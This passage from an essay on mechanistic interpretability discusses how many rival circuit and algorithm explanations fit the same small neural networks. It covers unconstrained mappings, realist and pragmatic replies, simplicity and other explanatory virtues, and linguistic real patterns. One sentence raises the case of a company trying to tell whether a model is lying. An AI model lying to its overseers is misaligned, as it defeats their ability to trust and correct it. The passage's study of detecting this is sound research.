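In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to try a very large number of explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each (units that each produce one activation), and one output. They trained the network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to identify the logical steps the network performs and the neurons that perform them.

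The researchers first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers without the rest of it. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or over 45,000 in total. In a second search, they started from two algorithms for "exclusive or" and swapped activations to find neurons that matched the algorithms' inner variables. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

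One neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher decides which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.2 for "on", the neuron computes OR, and with a threshold of 0.6 it computes AND.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond four tasks didn't reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

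These counts assume that every step is a logical operation with two possible values, and that two explanations conflict if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some of these conflicts are slight. In another network, one algorithm computes "at least one, and not both" and another computes "neither both nor none", using the same neurons with "on" and "off" exchanged. The two readings of the neuron in my example are also compatible, since the neuron distinguishes three cases and we could say that it counts the inputs that are 1. Such differences resemble the 15 ways of grouping Hull's factors. But explanations that put a step in different neurons can imply different results if someone removes one of those neurons.

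Networks often have more than one route to an answer, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Two neurons, A and B, each copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The network gives the right answers with only A, with only B, or with both, so all three circuits pass the usual test. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B and discards the circuit with both, which is the complete account.

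A different intervention can identify the complete explanation. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which refutes the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that only A matters. The explanation that includes both neurons fits both results. The ambiguity here lasts only until someone tries the right intervention, though that intervention may be hard to find in a large network.

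### Mappings that do the work

More interventions don't help if the mapping between the network and the algorithm can be adjusted to fit the results. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the mapping, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under these assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite pieces of text.
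- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions may not hold exactly in real networks, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they nearly do.

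The adding network shows roughly how such a match is possible. Suppose the network first computes b + c, but someone claims that it first computes a + b. Since every input leaves its own pattern of activations, a mapping can recover a, b and c from the pattern and then calculate a + b. If the claim implies that a swap will give 12, the third assumption guarantees that some pattern of activations makes the network output 12, so the mapping can select that pattern. The network's answers then match the claim because of calculations in the mapping. Smolin and Wilder limited their equations for z to prevent a similar trick.

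The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to continue text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the correct name, here "Juana". The proposed algorithm records which of the two people is giving, then names the other.

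With a flexible non-linear mapping, models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they couldn't do the task. The fifth assumption is therefore not necessary for a match in practice. But the match was poor when the test sentences contained names not seen in training. The mapping had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the algorithm in the model.

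Training doesn't always find a good mapping, even for familiar data. In a task with a much smaller network, one proposed algorithm copied the first input and then computed the answer. It matched the network on only about 50% of swaps, even with a non-linear mapping, probably because the mapping was not powerful enough.

### The realist reply

A realist can accept these results and still hold that a trained network implements one particular algorithm. The weights are fixed, and the network either performs a calculation or doesn't. On this view, rival explanations appear because researchers accept mappings that are too permissive, and they could find the right algorithm by requiring stricter ones.

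Some of the results on Pythia support this. Linear mappings, which can only pick out directions in the activations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's performance during training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes a linear account attractive, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so the mappings may have performed part of the computation themselves. Evidence also suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss.

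*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the proof with an old worry in philosophy that, if implementation is defined loosely enough, almost anything implements every computation. It suggests that a purely interventionist account of explanation, based only on what would happen if something were different, can't supply the restriction this definition needs.

A realist might justify preferring simple mappings by pointing to how the network works. Each layer starts by multiplying and adding the activations it receives, so it can immediately use a quantity that lies along a direction, but not one that takes a separate eight-layer network to extract. This is a good reason but not a conclusive one, because a large model may have dozens of layers left that could extract the quantity.

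Even if only linear mappings are allowed, the network with two hidden numbers can be described in more than one way. A realist can say that "sum and difference" and "the two inputs" describe the same calculation in different coordinates, just as two maps can describe the same town with different grids. That seems right, but then "this network computes the sum" means little more than that the sum can be recovered from its hidden numbers and that changing it has the expected effect. It doesn't mean that the network uses the sum in preference to the inputs.

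*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that explanations are simplified models for particular purposes. A researcher chooses which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure errors. Given those choices, which explanation does best is an objective matter, and if several tie, the researcher should report all of them. The paper says a realist can accept this procedure, since finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

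For some purposes, it may not matter which of several equally well-fitting explanations we choose. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use either. But the choice matters to a company that wants to know whether a model is lying if, under one explanation, the model represents the truth and, under another, it represents only the answer it is about to give.

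### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which is simpler or which explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want researchers to choose between explanations of neural networks in the same way. They cite two teams that studied the same task and produced apparently valid but inconsistent accounts of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that without agreed standards, other researchers can only suspend judgment or follow their own preferences.

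They define explanatory virtues as properties of an explanation that reliably indicate truth. The three they consider most useful for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve this score:

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data. If we measure accuracy and the explanation's length in bits, an exception that takes 10 bits to state but improves the fit by 6 lowers the score by 4, so it isn't worth adding. Dennett's test of a real pattern similarly counts the bits needed to state exceptions.

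Fruitfulness gives a good reason to reject the mappings that matched untrained models, because those mappings failed on new names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification, and they complain that researchers usually explain one circuit at a time without asking whether the same parts serve other tasks. A good account of a shared part would have to fit every task it serves, which should leave fewer rival explanations.

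Simplicity may not settle which explanation to prefer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three ways to measure it: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open question. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different account because it has one extra neuron.

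A further difficulty is that the smallest circuits in the network with two copies of X are incomplete. Researchers have found similar redundancy in real models. It may still be reasonable to prefer simple explanations, but treating simplicity as a guide to truth requires evidence that training tends to produce simple mechanisms.

### Real patterns in language

Someone who shares Dennett's view can look for what the rival explanations have in common. The 45,000 readings of one small network describe its neurons differently, but in all of them the network computes the exclusive-or function. By Dennett's standard, that pattern is real whichever reading is right.

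Linguists and philosophers discussed a similar idea in an exchange about whether language models can teach us anything about language. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe linguistic structures as real patterns. They think linguists have identified many of the most important ones, and that these patterns help explain both brains and language models.

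One example is turning statements into questions. The change from "The dog can swim" to "Can the dog swim?" fits two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. For "The dog that is barking can swim", the first rule gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" and the second gives the correct question, "Can the dog that is barking swim?"

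According to Futrell and Mahowald, an earlier type of network learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different training objective, and their models learned a rule based on sentence structure. Testing a model on new sentences can therefore show which rule it follows, even if many circuits could implement that rule.

Futrell and Mahowald also cite probes and interventions as evidence that models represent hierarchical structure internally, but they accept that models' implicit analyses of sentences can be wrong and don't always generalise the way people's do. They oppose the pessimistic view that a model may be so large that no explanation of it is short enough for people to understand. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, one of the commentators, calls their general position "a compelling middle path".

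They want researchers to look inside models to find out which representations are real, and they connect this aim with the commentaries by Millière and by Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman. This aim goes further than showing that the model's sentences follow a pattern, because a model could form questions correctly through one representation of the main clause or through many separate mechanisms. To find out which it uses, researchers again have to decide what mappings to allow between the linguist's description and the activations.

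### What complete access changes

The 1948 requirement that a hypothetical construct be compatible with the next lower level was hard to apply to libido because physiology was incomplete. It is easier to apply to a language model, because everything at the lower level can be observed. If someone claims that a particular group of activations holds a + b, and swapping those activations gives 15 instead of the predicted 12, the claim is false, and no one can defend it by appealing to an undiscovered process.

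But this is true only if the claim specifies how the activations correspond to a + b. If its defender can choose a new mapping after every failure, some mapping will fit, and the 1948 requirement no longer excludes anything. Researchers therefore need to state before the test which mappings they will accept, and to try the chosen mapping on new inputs.

If rival constructs all pass, they are all compatible with the network, and complete access to its numbers isn't enough to choose between them. The chemist who measured K as 12 likewise couldn't tell which combination of mass and speed had produced it, but weighing the gas would have left only one. The equivalent test for a network is an input or intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results, such as setting A to 1 while X is 0. If no such test exists even in principle, as when one explanation uses the two inputs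 and another uses their sum and difference, the explanations may just be different descriptions of the same calculation.
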